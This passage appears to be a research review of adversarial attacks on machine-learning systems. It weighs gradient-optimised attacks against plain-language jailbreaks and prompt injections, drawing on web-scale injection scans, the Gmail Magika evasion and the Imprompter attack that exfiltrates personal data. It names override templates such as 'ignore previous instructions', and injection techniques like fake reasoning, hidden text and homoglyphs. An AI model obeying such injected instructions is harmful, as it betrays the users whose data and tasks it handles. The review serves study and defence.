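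Some of these attacks also transferred well. In the researchers' sample, the 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had worked only on weaker models rarely worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Entrants could adapt a successful prompt from one model to the next, which may have made transfer look easier than it is. Even so, written attacks that worked on the strongest model transferred far better than most GCG suffixes do.

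Lack of access to model weights could explain why plain language was so common in this competition. Four of the 13 models had public weights, but the organisers concealed the models' names, so entrants couldn't easily tell which weights to download. An earlier competition that *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes also concealed the models' identities. Filters can't explain why plain language was so common, because the organisers asked for them to be switched off.

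The competition was still holding rounds in August 2026. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also mentions a new public contest against production agent harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. That contest may better show what works on real products.

### Models trained to attack

Language models can now write such attacks too. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections. It trained against a group of models that were learning to resist its attacks. The training took about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models.

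Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-Red on scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red found successful attacks in more scenarios than the human entrants had. It could try its attacks on the target before submitting one. During its training, it had also discovered the entrants' most successful strategy, planting fake reasoning. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses.

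GPT-Red's attacks on VLMs also use readable text. An image generator produces a complete picture, such as a coffee receipt with a false web address printed on it. The target model reads the address like any other text, so the attack doesn't need calculated pixel changes.

Wallace and colleagues note that methods for optimising strings often need access to the weights, require many queries and transfer poorly. OpenAI has its own models' weights, so its heavy investment in language-based attacks is stronger evidence of their value than the choices of entrants without that access. But OpenAI also wanted realistic training material, so for jailbreaks it rejected attempts that didn't resemble plausible user conversations. This would exclude most GCG suffixes, however well they worked.

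Much smaller models can also learn to attack. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), an attacker with 7 billion parameters succeeded on 72.5% of AdvBench requests to GPT-4.1 with a single message, and on 90% over several messages. Training raised these rates by 57 and 63 percentage points. Someone without GPT-4.1's weights may therefore have more success training an open-weight model to write persuasive prompts than using that model as a surrogate for GCG.

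### Why the order is reversed

With image classifiers, a few lines of gradient code reliably beat any human attacker. A classifier turns pixels into a label and can't take instructions, so a person can't ask it to call a cat a truck. A person also can't see which colour values to change to get that label, but the gradient shows them.

Developers train language models to understand requests and act on them, so a well-chosen request can itself be an attack. People have practised persuasion all their lives, and they can use the model's reply to decide what to try next. If the model refuses because a request sounds dangerous, the attacker can present it as fiction or as a routine office task. This feedback partly substitutes for a gradient, and the attacker can get it from any service that returns text.

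Nasr and colleagues compare attacks on language models to ordinary computer security, where most new attacks come from human ingenuity. Programs do better on their own when the problem is a simple search, such as guessing a password. Fooling an image classifier is closer to such a search than persuading an assistant is.

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that larger Phi-3 models followed instructions better, and they suggest that this may also make models more susceptible to jailbreaks. But Dziemian and colleagues found no significant relationship between a model's general ability and its vulnerability. Within the Claude family, the most capable model was the hardest to attack. Training can evidently teach a model whose instructions to ignore, so a more capable model isn't necessarily more vulnerable.

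GPT-Red's results suggest that humans' advantage over automated attacks may not last. But GPT-Red caught up with humans by using language better, so its success doesn't restore the advantage that gradient-based attacks had against image classifiers.

### What defenders gain from gradients

A developer testing its own model has the weights, so it doesn't need the attack to transfer. It also wants to know whether any input that works exists, including those few people would bother to look for, whereas an attacker needs only one and will usually take the easiest to find. Nasr and colleagues therefore assume an attacker who knows the defence and has plenty of computing power.

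The case for gradients is strongest for images, where PGD is reliable and takes little compute. Developers can also use PGD in training, by computing new adversarial images at every stage and teaching the model to handle them. According to Nasr and colleagues, only this kind of adversarial training has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack used in training. Training on a fixed set of old attacks fails once an attacker adapts.

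For text, gradients can reveal weaknesses that plain-language tests miss. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that extra safety training made a Qwen3 model more resistant to automated rewording but more vulnerable to GCG. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and in one test GPT-Red succeeded against it less than 4% of the time. The prompt-injection tests Wallace and colleagues describe use attacks written by GPT-Red or people, so they don't measure how well GPT-5.6 resists strings optimised with its own gradients. The researchers call the two approaches complementary.

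However, an unreliable attack is a poor test of the worst case. Data Sentinel's developers reported that it missed almost no attacks, including those made with GCG, but Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement-learning attack later got past it every time. GCG can reveal a real weakness in a defence, but when it fails, the cause may be a poor search rather than a strong defence.

A company with limited time also has to decide which weaknesses to fix first. Microsoft advises making an attack take more resources than it is worth to the attacker. Attackers can use the easiest method that works, so blocking optimised strings achieves little while a polite email still succeeds.

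## Records of attacks on deployed systems

Records of real attacks are more direct evidence of what attackers do in practice than red-team exercises or competitions, whose participants attack because someone asked them to. The records described here cover phishing pages, incident databases and instructions hidden on public web pages. None identifies an attacker who computed a gradient, but most come from searches that would probably have missed an optimised input.

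### The phishing pages behind the slogan

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* grew out of a July 2022 research seminar where people from industry repeatedly said that real attackers guess. To test this, Apruzzese and colleagues, including staff from Meta and the security company Norton, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms involving AI. They found no incident that stemmed from an adversarial example or a gradient. Because the database only contains incidents that someone noticed and reported, they also asked a cybersecurity company for data from its phishing detector, a deep-learning system in everyday use.

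In July 2022, a phishing detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 phishing webpages, which experts had to check by hand. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The researchers then examined 100 of the remaining pages, which seemed designed to evade detection. Yuan, Hao and colleagues report in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) that these pages used tricks such as blurring a brand's logo or adding a pattern to the background. Apruzzese and colleagues note that such techniques have been known for decades and still work against modern systems.

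This is good evidence that crude tricks can work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses gradients. The 9,000 samples all fell close to the detector's boundary between phishing and legitimate pages, so they would not include a page optimised until the detector confidently judged it legitimate. A small calculated change to a logo would also be hard to recognise by eye. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge this problem on their conference poster, calling the proof they would need a "probatio diabolica", a legal term for proof that is impossible to supply. They add that real attackers may compute gradients, and call for research on the forensics of adversarial examples.

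The phishers may have lost some victims by using crude tricks. Yuan and colleagues showed screenshots of web pages to 470 people and asked which were phishing. Participants recognised the evasive pages from the company's data more easily than ordinary phishing pages. An invisible change to the pixels would avoid this problem, so phishers would benefit from using gradients to find one. However, the comparison is rough because the two sets of pages came from different sources and may have differed in other ways. Unlike most victims, the participants also knew to look for phishing.

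Apruzzese and colleagues' other two case studies concern the resources an attack requires. One describes Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers. The first layers block large-scale attacks, such as those that send many queries to learn how the system responds. Few events reach the last layer, where deep learning helps most. The system also doesn't respond immediately, so a spammer may not know which layer stopped a message or whether machine learning was involved. This makes it very hard to estimate a gradient from the system's responses.

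The third case study is a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and was the last to submit, while the third-place team used 608 and was the first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Papers on adversarial attacks usually measure effort in queries, which, as the contest shows, leaves out the attacker's time. The contest is weaker evidence of whether the teams would have preferred gradients, because they didn't have the detector's weights.

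### From phishing detectors to language models

These case studies all concern classifiers. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that a real attacker chooses the easiest way to reach a goal. The same argument applies to language models, where the easiest way is usually a plain request.

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* gives the example of an attacker who alters the pixels of a medical scan so that a classifier reports cancer. Anyone who can get into the hospital's systems to change the scan could more easily change the patient's record. The paper also reviews supposedly real-world attacks, mostly from a catalogue kept by the research organisation MITRE. It excludes cases that had no independent account or relied on human effort alone, and adds some well-known academic attacks, for a total of eight examples. It suggests that white-box attacks are absent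 from real-world records because they are difficult to carry out.

That explanation is weaker for language models, because anyone can download the weights of a capable one. The reasons given for network intrusion detectors also apply only partly to language models. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* argues that attackers don't have these detectors' gradients, can't query them from outside, and can't freely change the features of network traffic because those features depend too closely on each other. But anyone can query a public chatbot, and a jailbreaker can add any string of tokens to a request.

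A prompt injection is more like the phishing case, because the attacker often gets no feedback. Apruzzese and colleagues call systems that give attackers no feedback "invisible". Their findings are therefore a better guide to prompt injections than to jailbreaks, and records of prompt injections are now available for comparison.

### Google's scan of the public web

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for prompt injections on public web pages. The search used Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages. Software first looked for well-known phrases such as "if you are an AI". Most of the matches came from articles and teaching material about prompt injection, so Google's Gemini model then classified the text as part of the page's normal content or out of place, and people reviewed the results.

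Google sorted most of the injections into six categories:

- Pranks, such as telling an assistant to change its tone.
- Guidance from website owners about what an AI summary should include.
- Attempts to make assistants recommend one business over others.
- Attempts to keep AI agents away, including one that sent them to a page of text that never finished loading.
- Attempts to steal data, of which there were few.
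- Commands to delete the files on a user's computer.

The post reports no optimised strings. It describes the malicious injections as unsophisticated and mostly the work of individuals who seemed to be experimenting or joking. Google also found no significant number of advanced attacks, such as the data-theft prompts that security researchers published in 2025. If attackers had not yet widely used even prompts they could copy, the absence of gradient-based attacks may have little to do with gradients. Attackers may have had little interest in injecting web pages so far.

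That interest may be growing. Google found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. Its post gives no counts, so the increase could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Google also doesn't say whether it adjusted the figure for differences in snapshot size. It expects attacks to become more common and sophisticated because AI systems are becoming more valuable targets and attackers can use AI agents to automate their work.

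### Fifteen thousand injections

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and Pellegrino, 2026) provides the counts that Google's post lacks. The researchers compiled 3,963 phrases that suggest an injection by collecting examples from research papers and industry reports and varying the wording. They searched for these phrases in 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot. They also searched Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for connected machines.

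The search produced 31,206 matches. The researchers checked them using rules and manual review, and confirmed 15,387 as injections. Of these, 12,075 came from Common Crawl, where they appeared on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

The researchers grouped the injections by purpose, and some have more than one:

| Purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting or degrading an AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 |
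| Protecting personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Identifying AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Overriding the task, with no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Manipulating reputations | 1,521 | 139 |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 |

On Common Crawl, website operators had placed 81% of the injections on their own sites, often to interfere with programs that collect content for AI systems. Most of the people responsible were therefore not attackers in the usual sense. About half of the injections were in HTTP headers, which web servers send with a page but browsers don't display. Someone trying to interfere with every AI crawler that visits has little reason to spend hours optimising a string for one model. People who manipulate reputations or steal data have the most to gain, but their injections make up only about a tenth of the total. Although the sample is large, it contains few attackers who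 might have considered using gradients.

The wording was also repetitive, with 54 of the 363 templates accounting for 95% of the injections. The most common template, which appeared 3,504 times, was an instruction to ignore the model's existing instructions and return random numbers. Nearly all the injections were direct attempts to replace the model's task, and 43% also used language typical of jailbreaks. None of the eight techniques listed in the study or its ten most common templates involves an optimised string. But the list of techniques came from earlier research and had no category for optimised strings, so the researchers could not have identified one through this classification. An optimised string that appeared on only one page would most likely be among the 144 templates that occurred once.

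Khodayari and colleagues also tested the injections on 13 models in 5,200 trials. Models followed them in up to 8% of trials when they received the page as plain text, and in about 1% or fewer when the page's structure was preserved. These low rates complicate the argument that attackers ignore gradients because plain language works well enough. Plain language did work in competitions, where skilled people could revise their attempts, but most of these web injections would have failed. A serious attacker would therefore have had reason to look for a better method, although the easiest improvement would usually be to write a better prompt.

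### What Unit 42 saw

Security companies also find injections in data from their own products. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report by Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, lists 22 techniques that attackers used on web pages. Some hide the injected text from people, for example with white letters on a white background. Others disguise it from filters by encoding it, splitting it across the page or replacing letters with identical-looking ones from another alphabet. The wording was mainly social engineering, such as presenting an instruction as a security update.

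None of the techniques Unit 42 describes uses an optimised string. The one that looks most similar is "garbled text", an ordinary instruction broken up with odd punctuation. A filter that matches fixed phrases might miss it, but a language model could still interpret it.

The most informative case is a scam advertisement for "military glasses", which Unit 42 first reported in December 2025. The page contained 24 attempts to make an AI system approve the advertisement. Its creator had evidently put real effort into them, and had numbered the methods in the page's code. The goal also suited token forcing, because the attacker knew in advance that the output should be "approved". Yet the attacker repeated a plain instruction in many disguises. An attacker who doesn't know which model reviews the advertisement can't confidently choose a surrogate, whereas a plain instruction might work on any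 model. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack succeeding against a deployed advertisement checker.

Other security companies report similar methods. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, Zscaler documented two real campaigns, a payment scam disguised as software documentation and an imitation of a cryptocurrency service. Both hid written instructions in parts of the page that people don't see. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Forcepoint found the same injection templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tools. Such reuse could make it worthwhile to optimise a string, but so far the shared templates seem to be written rather than optimised.

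### What researchers publish

Optimised attacks are much more common in research papers. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) reviewed 37 papers on prompt injection attacks published up to October 2025. Of these, 23 used hand-written templates, text written by a language model or special encodings. The other 14 used an automated search to optimise the attack, six with gradients and eight with methods such as genetic algorithms, which combine and mutate earlier attempts.

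Gradient methods appear in 16% of the attack papers. If they had the same share of the templates that Khodayari and colleagues found, there would be about 59 among the 363. The two shares differ greatly, but they measure different things. Researchers publish a method because it is new, whereas website owners copy what they have seen elsewhere. Each paper also counts once, however many people use its method. The survey left out papers on jailbreaks, so it doesn't measure how common gradient methods are in research on language models as a whole.

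In an earlier count, Apruzzese and colleagues went through 1,549 papers from the four leading computer security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and found 88 on adversarial machine learning. Only three of these gave any cost in money, and none measured human effort. If researchers rarely consider how much money and effort an attack takes, a method's popularity in papers is weak evidence of its appeal to criminals.

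Research on prompt injection may be moving closer to practice. Wang and colleagues found that 28 of the 37 papers assumed an attacker without access to the model's weights, and that this assumption had become more common in recent work. They also warn that most defences have been tested only against written templates. These templates resemble what people currently put on web pages, but the tests don't show how well the defences would work if attackers began to use optimisation.

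### How the search method shapes the record

How often each kind of attack appears in a record depends on how many occurred and how likely the search was to find them. Suppose there are 100 plain injections for every optimised one. If a search finds half of the plain ones but only one in 200 of the optimised ones, the record will contain 10,000 plain injections for every optimised one, making optimised injections look 100 times rarer than they are.

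Google's search and the one by Khodayari and colleagues both began with known phrases. Neither would have found a string made entirely of unrelated tokens, because such a string contains no known phrase. Their failure to find any is therefore almost no evidence of how many exist. The two studies also can't confirm each other on this point, because they used similar methods on the same archive.

The searches could still have found some optimised strings. An attacker might write "ignore all previous instructions", state the new task and then add an optimised suffix. This is the usual form of a GCG attack. The opening words would match the list, and the reviewers would probably notice the gibberish after them, since Khodayari and colleagues extracted 1,000 characters of context around each match. The records are therefore modest evidence that attacks combining a listed phrase with an optimised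 suffix are rare on the public web.

A search might find fluent optimised text, but a reviewer would have no reason to doubt that a person wrote it. Methods that keep perplexity low could therefore be in use without their output being labelled as optimised in any of these records.

All of these searches were for text, so they would have missed an image with altered pixels. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media, pages behind a login and sites that disallow crawlers. It doesn't include emails or shared documents either, which are obvious places to plant an injection for an office assistant.

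Scans of web pages miss jailbreaks because users type them into chats that only they and the company can see. The scans therefore provide no evidence about how often people try GCG suffixes on chatbots. Apart from incident reports, outsiders have only indirect signs of this, such as Microsoft's observation that hand-written jailbreaks circulate more widely on forums.

Finding an optimised string wouldn't prove that its creator had used gradients. In response to the slogan "real attackers don't compute gradients", *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could choose GCG's token replacements at random, as RAILS does. The resulting string might look much the same. The difference hardly matters to most defenders, but it means that even a perfect search of the web could not settle whether the slogan is literally true.

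### A search that could find optimised inputs

The simplest improvement would be to search for the many adversarial suffixes that researchers have published. Khodayari and colleagues used an algorithm that looks for thousands of phrases in a single pass, so adding a few hundred more would take little work. This would show whether anyone is pasting published suffixes into web pages, but it would miss new ones.

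To find new strings, a search could measure the perplexity of short stretches of text. Khodayari and colleagues rejected perplexity as too expensive for more than a billion pages. A rough calculation shows what it might cost. Their data came to about 200 tebibytes, or some 55 trillion tokens at four bytes each. A small language model with 100 million parameters would need

2 × 10⁸ × 5.5×10¹³ = 1.1×10²² operations.

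At 10¹⁴ operations a second, searching all the pages would take about 30,000 hours on one accelerator and cost about $90,000 at $3 an hour. That is a lot for a small academic team but not for a company like Google. Searching a random tenth of the pages would cost about $9,000.

False alarms would be a bigger problem. Web pages often contain computer code, product numbers and badly translated text, all of which can have high perplexity. If the filter flagged one page in 10,000, it would still flag 120,000 of the 1.2 billion pages, almost four times the number of matches that Khodayari and colleagues had to check.

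A second stage could test what the suspicious text does. Software would give several open-weight models the page as it is, without the text, and with the text's tokens shuffled. If only the original order made the models do something unusual, the text was probably optimised. This test would miss strings optimised for other models, since most suffixes transfer poorly. It would work best with the models that attackers are most likely to use as surrogates.

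If investigators had a good guess about the surrogate model and the output the attacker wanted, they could replace the string's tokens one at a time and measure the attack loss. Few replacements would lower the loss if a long search had already improved the string, whereas many would in ordinary text. This could provide evidence for the forensics that Apruzzese and colleagues called for, but it would not distinguish a gradient-based search from a random one.

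For images, a search could instead have a model describe each picture before and after slight smoothing, and flag those whose descriptions changed completely. In Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's tests, smoothing weakened many of the attacks on image description, so this would catch some altered pictures and miss others. If an unaltered copy existed elsewhere on the web, software could also compare the two pixel by pixel. Small differences spread over nearly the whole picture would be suspicious, although compression can cause these too.

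Any such search should also measure how much it misses. The researchers could hide known optimised strings in the data and count how many the search finds. Suppose it finds half of them and then examines a million random pages without finding a real one. A standard statistical rule puts the upper limit, with 95% confidence, at

3 / (1,000,000 × 0.5) = 6 per million pages.

Khodayari and colleagues found injections on about 8 pages per million. A search of this size could therefore show that optimised injections are probably less common than plain ones, but not by how much. A search would have to cover about 75 million pages to show that they are at least 100 times rarer.

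The best evidence on jailbreaks is in the logs of companies that run chatbots. A company could report what share of all messages contain a published suffix and what share contain a stretch of very high perplexity. It could also check how the model responded to each one to tell whether people rarely try such strings or often try them and fail. Google's April report covers only web pages, not messages to its own chatbot, Gemini.

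## Case reports of optimised attacks on products, and surveys of practitioners

Web searches would probably miss an optimised input, but researchers have made their own and shown that they work on real products. In the first two cases below, the researchers had the weights of the product's own model or a closely related one, and the maker later changed the product. A review of supposedly real-world attacks and a survey of practitioners help to show how unusual such access is.

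### A file-type detector inside Gmail

The best-documented case concerns Gmail, which relied on a small neural network called Magika as part of its malware detection. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, attacked it with the Gmail team's permission. All of them worked at Google or Google DeepMind. (Nasr also led the study of twelve defences, *The Attacker Moves Second*, which is separate work.)

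Running every malware scanner on every attachment would be too slow and expensive, so Gmail checks each file for signs of known malware, identifies its type, and sends it to a scanner for that type. Magika helps identify the type. It reads the first, middle and last 512 bytes of a file and gives a probability for each of 113 file types. If an attacker makes Magika mistake a PDF for a Windows program, the file goes to the wrong scanner, so the attacker doesn't have to fool the PDF scanner.

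Google had published Magika's weights, and Gmail used the same ones. The researchers guessed this and confirmed it by sending files through Gmail and comparing its behaviour with the public version's. With the weights, they could compute exact gradients for a model that Gmail was running.

The attack on Magika adapted GCG by treating bytes as tokens. It used the gradient to choose which of the file's existing bytes to change, rather than adding a suffix. In a first test on 1,130 files, which ignored whether the altered files would still open, changing five bytes fooled Magika 90% of the time. A second test, on seven common formats, changed only parts that don't affect how the file works, such as comments. Reaching the same success rate took 13 bytes, less than 1% of what Magika reads. With no limit on the number of bytes, the attack always succeeded.

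These figures are for Magika alone. The researchers tested Gmail as a whole with a single malicious PDF, which Gmail delivered to a second account they controlled. They had to remove ".pdf" from the file's name, because Gmail seemed to send any file with that ending to the PDF scanner regardless of Magika's output. They had also chosen a PDF that popular antivirus programs didn't detect. The paper doesn't report what happened to the same renamed file without the optimised bytes, so it isn't clear how much those bytes contributed. The renamed file opened normally on one version of Linux, but on other systems the victim might have had to restore the ending first.

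### Making the public weights useless

The simplest fix would be to retrain Magika and keep the new weights secret, so that attackers could optimise only on surrogates such as the public version. Attacks that changed ten bytes succeeded 35% of the time when optimised on one surrogate, compared with 90% when optimised on the target itself. But the researchers could train more surrogates, and attacks optimised on many at once did almost as well as those optimised on the target. Secretly changing which bytes the model reads failed for the same reason. Chatbots are harder to attack this way, plausibly because few attackers could afford to train even one comparable model.

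Nasr and colleagues also tried adversarial training, but it protected the model only against attacks that changed no more bytes than the training examples did. It lowered accuracy on unaltered files from 99% to 97% when the training used ten-byte changes, and to below 90% when it used 15-byte changes.

Google's fix for Gmail scrambles the bytes before the model reads them, using a secret key and one round of AES, a standard encryption method. AES is designed so that nobody can predict how a small change in the input will affect the output without the key. The researchers trained 512 surrogates with other keys and optimised attacks on all of them, but the attacks still had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file. More rounds of AES would have reduced the model's accuracy much more.

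Having to change fifty bytes is not much of an obstacle in itself. The researchers point out that attackers have no reason to keep the changes small, since nobody judges a malicious file by how it looks, and that most common formats have room for more than 1,000 altered bytes. Enough random changes can also fool the new model. The main effect of the fix is that downloading the public version no longer helps attackers. They could still send many variants through Gmail and see which ones arrive.

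Nasr and colleagues accept that there are very few known cases of attackers using gradients to cause harm, and cite the usual explanation that other methods are easier. They present Gmail as an exception, because directing a malware file away from a specialised scanner took only a standard algorithm and a free download, while hiding malware from the scanner itself is laborious. They don't claim that anyone had attacked Gmail this way before them.

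Gradients were unusually attractive here because the weights were public, and the attacker knew exactly which output to aim for and could test a file by emailing it to themselves. Like an image classifier, the detector also couldn't be persuaded with words to give a wrong answer. Nasr and colleagues expect more products to contain machine-learning components that outsiders wouldn't suspect, and urge researchers to look for attacks on them.

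### An unreadable prompt that steals personal details

In the second case, Fu, Li and colleagues (2024) attacked two chat assistants, Mistral's LeChat and ChatGLM, in *Imprompter*. In their main scenario, a user who wants help with a cover letter finds a prompt on a sharing site and pastes it into the chat. The unreadable prompt makes the assistant collect personal details from the conversation and put them in the address of an invisible image. When the browser loads the image, it sends the details to the attacker's server, and to the user the prompt seems to have done nothing.

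The researchers didn't have either product's weights, so they optimised their prompts on models that the two makers had published from the same families, with 12 and 9 billion parameters. The task was harder than forcing an affirmative opening, because the model had to produce a complete and correctly formed command whose content depended on the conversation. They started with a plain instruction and optimised it over 100 sample conversations, while also favouring wording that a person couldn't understand. Each search on these two models took between 15 and 27 hours on one processor. At $3 an hour, that would cost at most about $80.

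On LeChat, the attack produced a working image address every time, and about 80% of the stolen details it sent were correct. The success rate of nearly 80% in the paper's summary measures the accuracy of these details. The attack also worked on ChatGLM more than 80% of the time.

These rates are far higher than those for most transferred text attacks, probably because the surrogates were so similar to the targets. Fu and colleagues looked for products with open-weight relatives, and only these two met all their requirements. Their results therefore don't show how well such an attack would work on a product without an open-weight relative.

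They also compared the optimised prompts with plain instructions on the open-weight models. The table shows how often each produced a correctly formed command in 100 new conversations, averaged over three runs:

| Model and type of command | Plain instruction | Optimised prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo, image | 86% | 90% |
| GLM-4, browser, first format | 32% | 92% |
| GLM-4, browser, second format | 64% | 87% |
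| GLM-4, image | 0% | 84–90% |

On Mistral's model, the plain instruction worked almost as often as the optimised prompts. It may have collected less useful information. By GPT-4o's ratings, it captured something important in 38% of conversations, compared with 84% for the best optimised prompt, though Fu and colleagues consider these ratings unreliable. Optimisation made a much bigger difference on GLM-4. But each comparison used only one plain instruction, and a person might have found a better one after a few tries.

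The main benefit of optimisation on Mistral's model was therefore to hide the prompt's purpose from the user. The strange wording that hides the purpose also makes the prompt easy for software to detect. The optimised prompts had perplexities of about 4,700 to 39,000, measured with a model that gives ordinary text a perplexity below 10. A perplexity filter would probably have rejected all of them.

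Mistral removed the danger differently, by restricting images in LeChat's replies, as Willison (2024) reports in *This prompt can make an AI chatbot identify and extract personal details*. The data had left through those images, so the restriction also protects against attacks written as plain instructions. Meta's assistant already had a similar restriction, which removed any web address the model wrote, so Fu and colleagues had to build their own assistant without it to test Meta's Llama 3.1.

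### Eight "real-world" attacks

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* argues that such ordinary measures are often enough. The review counts an attack as real-world only if it took place outside a laboratory and the attacker meant to cause harm. It checks its eight published cases, most of them from MITRE's catalogue, for six reasons to doubt the risk:

- The attacker passed up an easier way to reach the same goal.
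- The attack wouldn't give a real attacker what they wanted.
- Security measures outside machine learning would largely prevent it.
- It took place only in an academic setting with curated data.
- Academics attacked a realistic or live system without malice.
- Someone reported the weakness and the company acted on it. A criminal would have had reason to use it, but there may be no confirmed case.

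| Case | What happened | Reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Cylance antivirus | Text from the product's list of trusted software made malware seem harmless | Reported to the company |
| Machine translation | Researchers copied a service by querying it | Academic setting, no malice, little gain |
| Face recognition company | A badly configured server exposed data and code | Reported to the company |
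| Adversarial hat | A printed patch hindered face recognition | Academic setting, little gain, easier methods |
| Proofpoint spam filter | An attack built on a copy of the filter transferred to the original | Little gain, reported to the company |
| Chinese tax office | Fraudsters used stolen photos and deepfakes to pass face checks | Ordinary security would have helped |
| Search results | Google presented evidence that Bing was copying its results | None |
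| Voice verification | A sound played during speech fooled the system | Academic setting, little gain, ordinary security would have helped |

Six of the eight cases are academic work or reports of a weakness. The tax fraud is the only case in which the review reports that criminals made money, about $77 million. They impersonated people to do it, and the review mentions no optimised change to an image.

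The proportions mean little, however, because the review added well-known academic attacks to those from the catalogue, which increased the share of academic cases. The review, which first circulated in 2023, also has no cases involving a chatbot or a VLM.

A reported weakness isn't necessarily minor either. The review itself considers robust machine learning one of the few workable defences for Cylance, because anyone could buy the antivirus program and take it apart. The same reasoning applies to Magika, whose weights anyone could download, making it an exception to the review's view that white-box attacks are generally impractical.

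Gmail also provides a test of one of the review's recommendations, to retrain models regularly so that attacks stop working. In support, the review cites research in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time. Nasr and colleagues had much the same success rate with one surrogate, 35%, but raised it by training more surrogates. Retraining may therefore stop only casual attackers.

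### When a robust model is worth its cost

The review supports its argument with a simple cost model. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. If every error costs the same, and training costs nothing extra, a robust model is worthwhile only if

z < A × p.

If a standard model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, a robust model can lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy before it does worse overall. Robust models usually lose more than that and are expensive to train, so the review advises most companies not to build them.

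But an error caused by an attacker can cost much more than an ordinary one, as the review acknowledges. If it costs k times as much, the review's starting equation gives

z < kpA / (1 − p + kp).

With k = 100 and the other numbers unchanged, the robust model can lose up to about 48 points. The review's advice therefore depends heavily on the assumption that all errors are equally harmful.

For Magika, training against ten-byte changes lowered accuracy by two points. If all errors were equally harmful, this training would be worthwhile only if more than about 2% of files were attacks. If a missed attack were 100 times as harmful as an ordinary error, about one attack in 5,000 files would be enough. These estimates favour robust training, because the formula assumes that the robust model handles attacks as accurately as ordinary files.

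The review has no known value for p either, and its estimates are based partly on judgement. It assumes attacks are rare to show that the risk is low, which is reasonable for setting a budget but isn't independent evidence that they are rare. It also warns that if companies improve only their ordinary security, adversarial attacks will eventually become the easiest option left. It recommends that governments, banks and suppliers of widely used models work on robustness now.

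### How often attackers have the access they need

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked people who build AI systems what outsiders can access. They ran an anonymous questionnaire from April to July 2023. Of the 271 practitioners who answered at least part of it, 201 completed it. The researchers recruited participants through personal contacts, social media and online AI communities, and didn't invite people who only used tools like ChatGPT. Just over half of the participants worked at companies with models in production.

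Respondents described one project each. They stated whether outsiders could get the training data or the model, send it inputs and see its outputs, and how many inputs an outsider could send. The results for attacks on a finished model were:

| What outsiders can do | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Obtain the model | 7.7% |
| Obtain the model and send inputs to the deployed system | 4.1% |
| Send inputs and see outputs, with or without the model | 34.6% |

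White-box attacks require access to the model and a way to send it inputs, and both were available for about 11 of the 271 systems (4.1%). Even if the sample were random, so few cases would leave the true share uncertain, at roughly 2% to 7%. Grosse and colleagues suggest that this low exposure may help explain why so few incidents are known.

Query limits also matter to an attacker who must estimate a gradient from a system's outputs. About 16% of respondents allowed fewer than 100 queries and another 16% set no limit, but only 5% allowed between 100 and 1,000. Eight of the 11 query-based attacks in the survey that the researchers used for comparison needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. These eight attacks would run out of queries on systems that allowed fewer than 100 but would be feasible on those with no limit.

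Lack of access can explain some of the rarity, but 4.1% of all deployed systems would still be many potential targets. The figure may also underestimate how often an attacker can compute a useful gradient. About 48% of respondents said they fine-tuned models made by others, and if the original model is public, an attacker can use it as a surrogate, as Fu and colleagues did with LeChat.

The survey is a better guide to classifiers than to chatbots. It ended in July 2023, the month GCG appeared, and more than half of the respondents worked with inputs of at most 1,000 numbers, far fewer than a typical photograph contains. Most respondents worked for companies in Europe or North America, and the questionnaire was in English.

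Respondents could report only the access they knew about. A practitioner might believe a model is private when a former employee has a copy or the product's app contains the weights. Grosse and colleagues therefore note that the real exposure may be higher than reported. The survey measured opportunities for an attack, not whether anyone used them. The researchers also asked respondents to rate, from 1 to 100, how likely they were to notice an attack, but the answers centred on 50 and were too uninformative to use.
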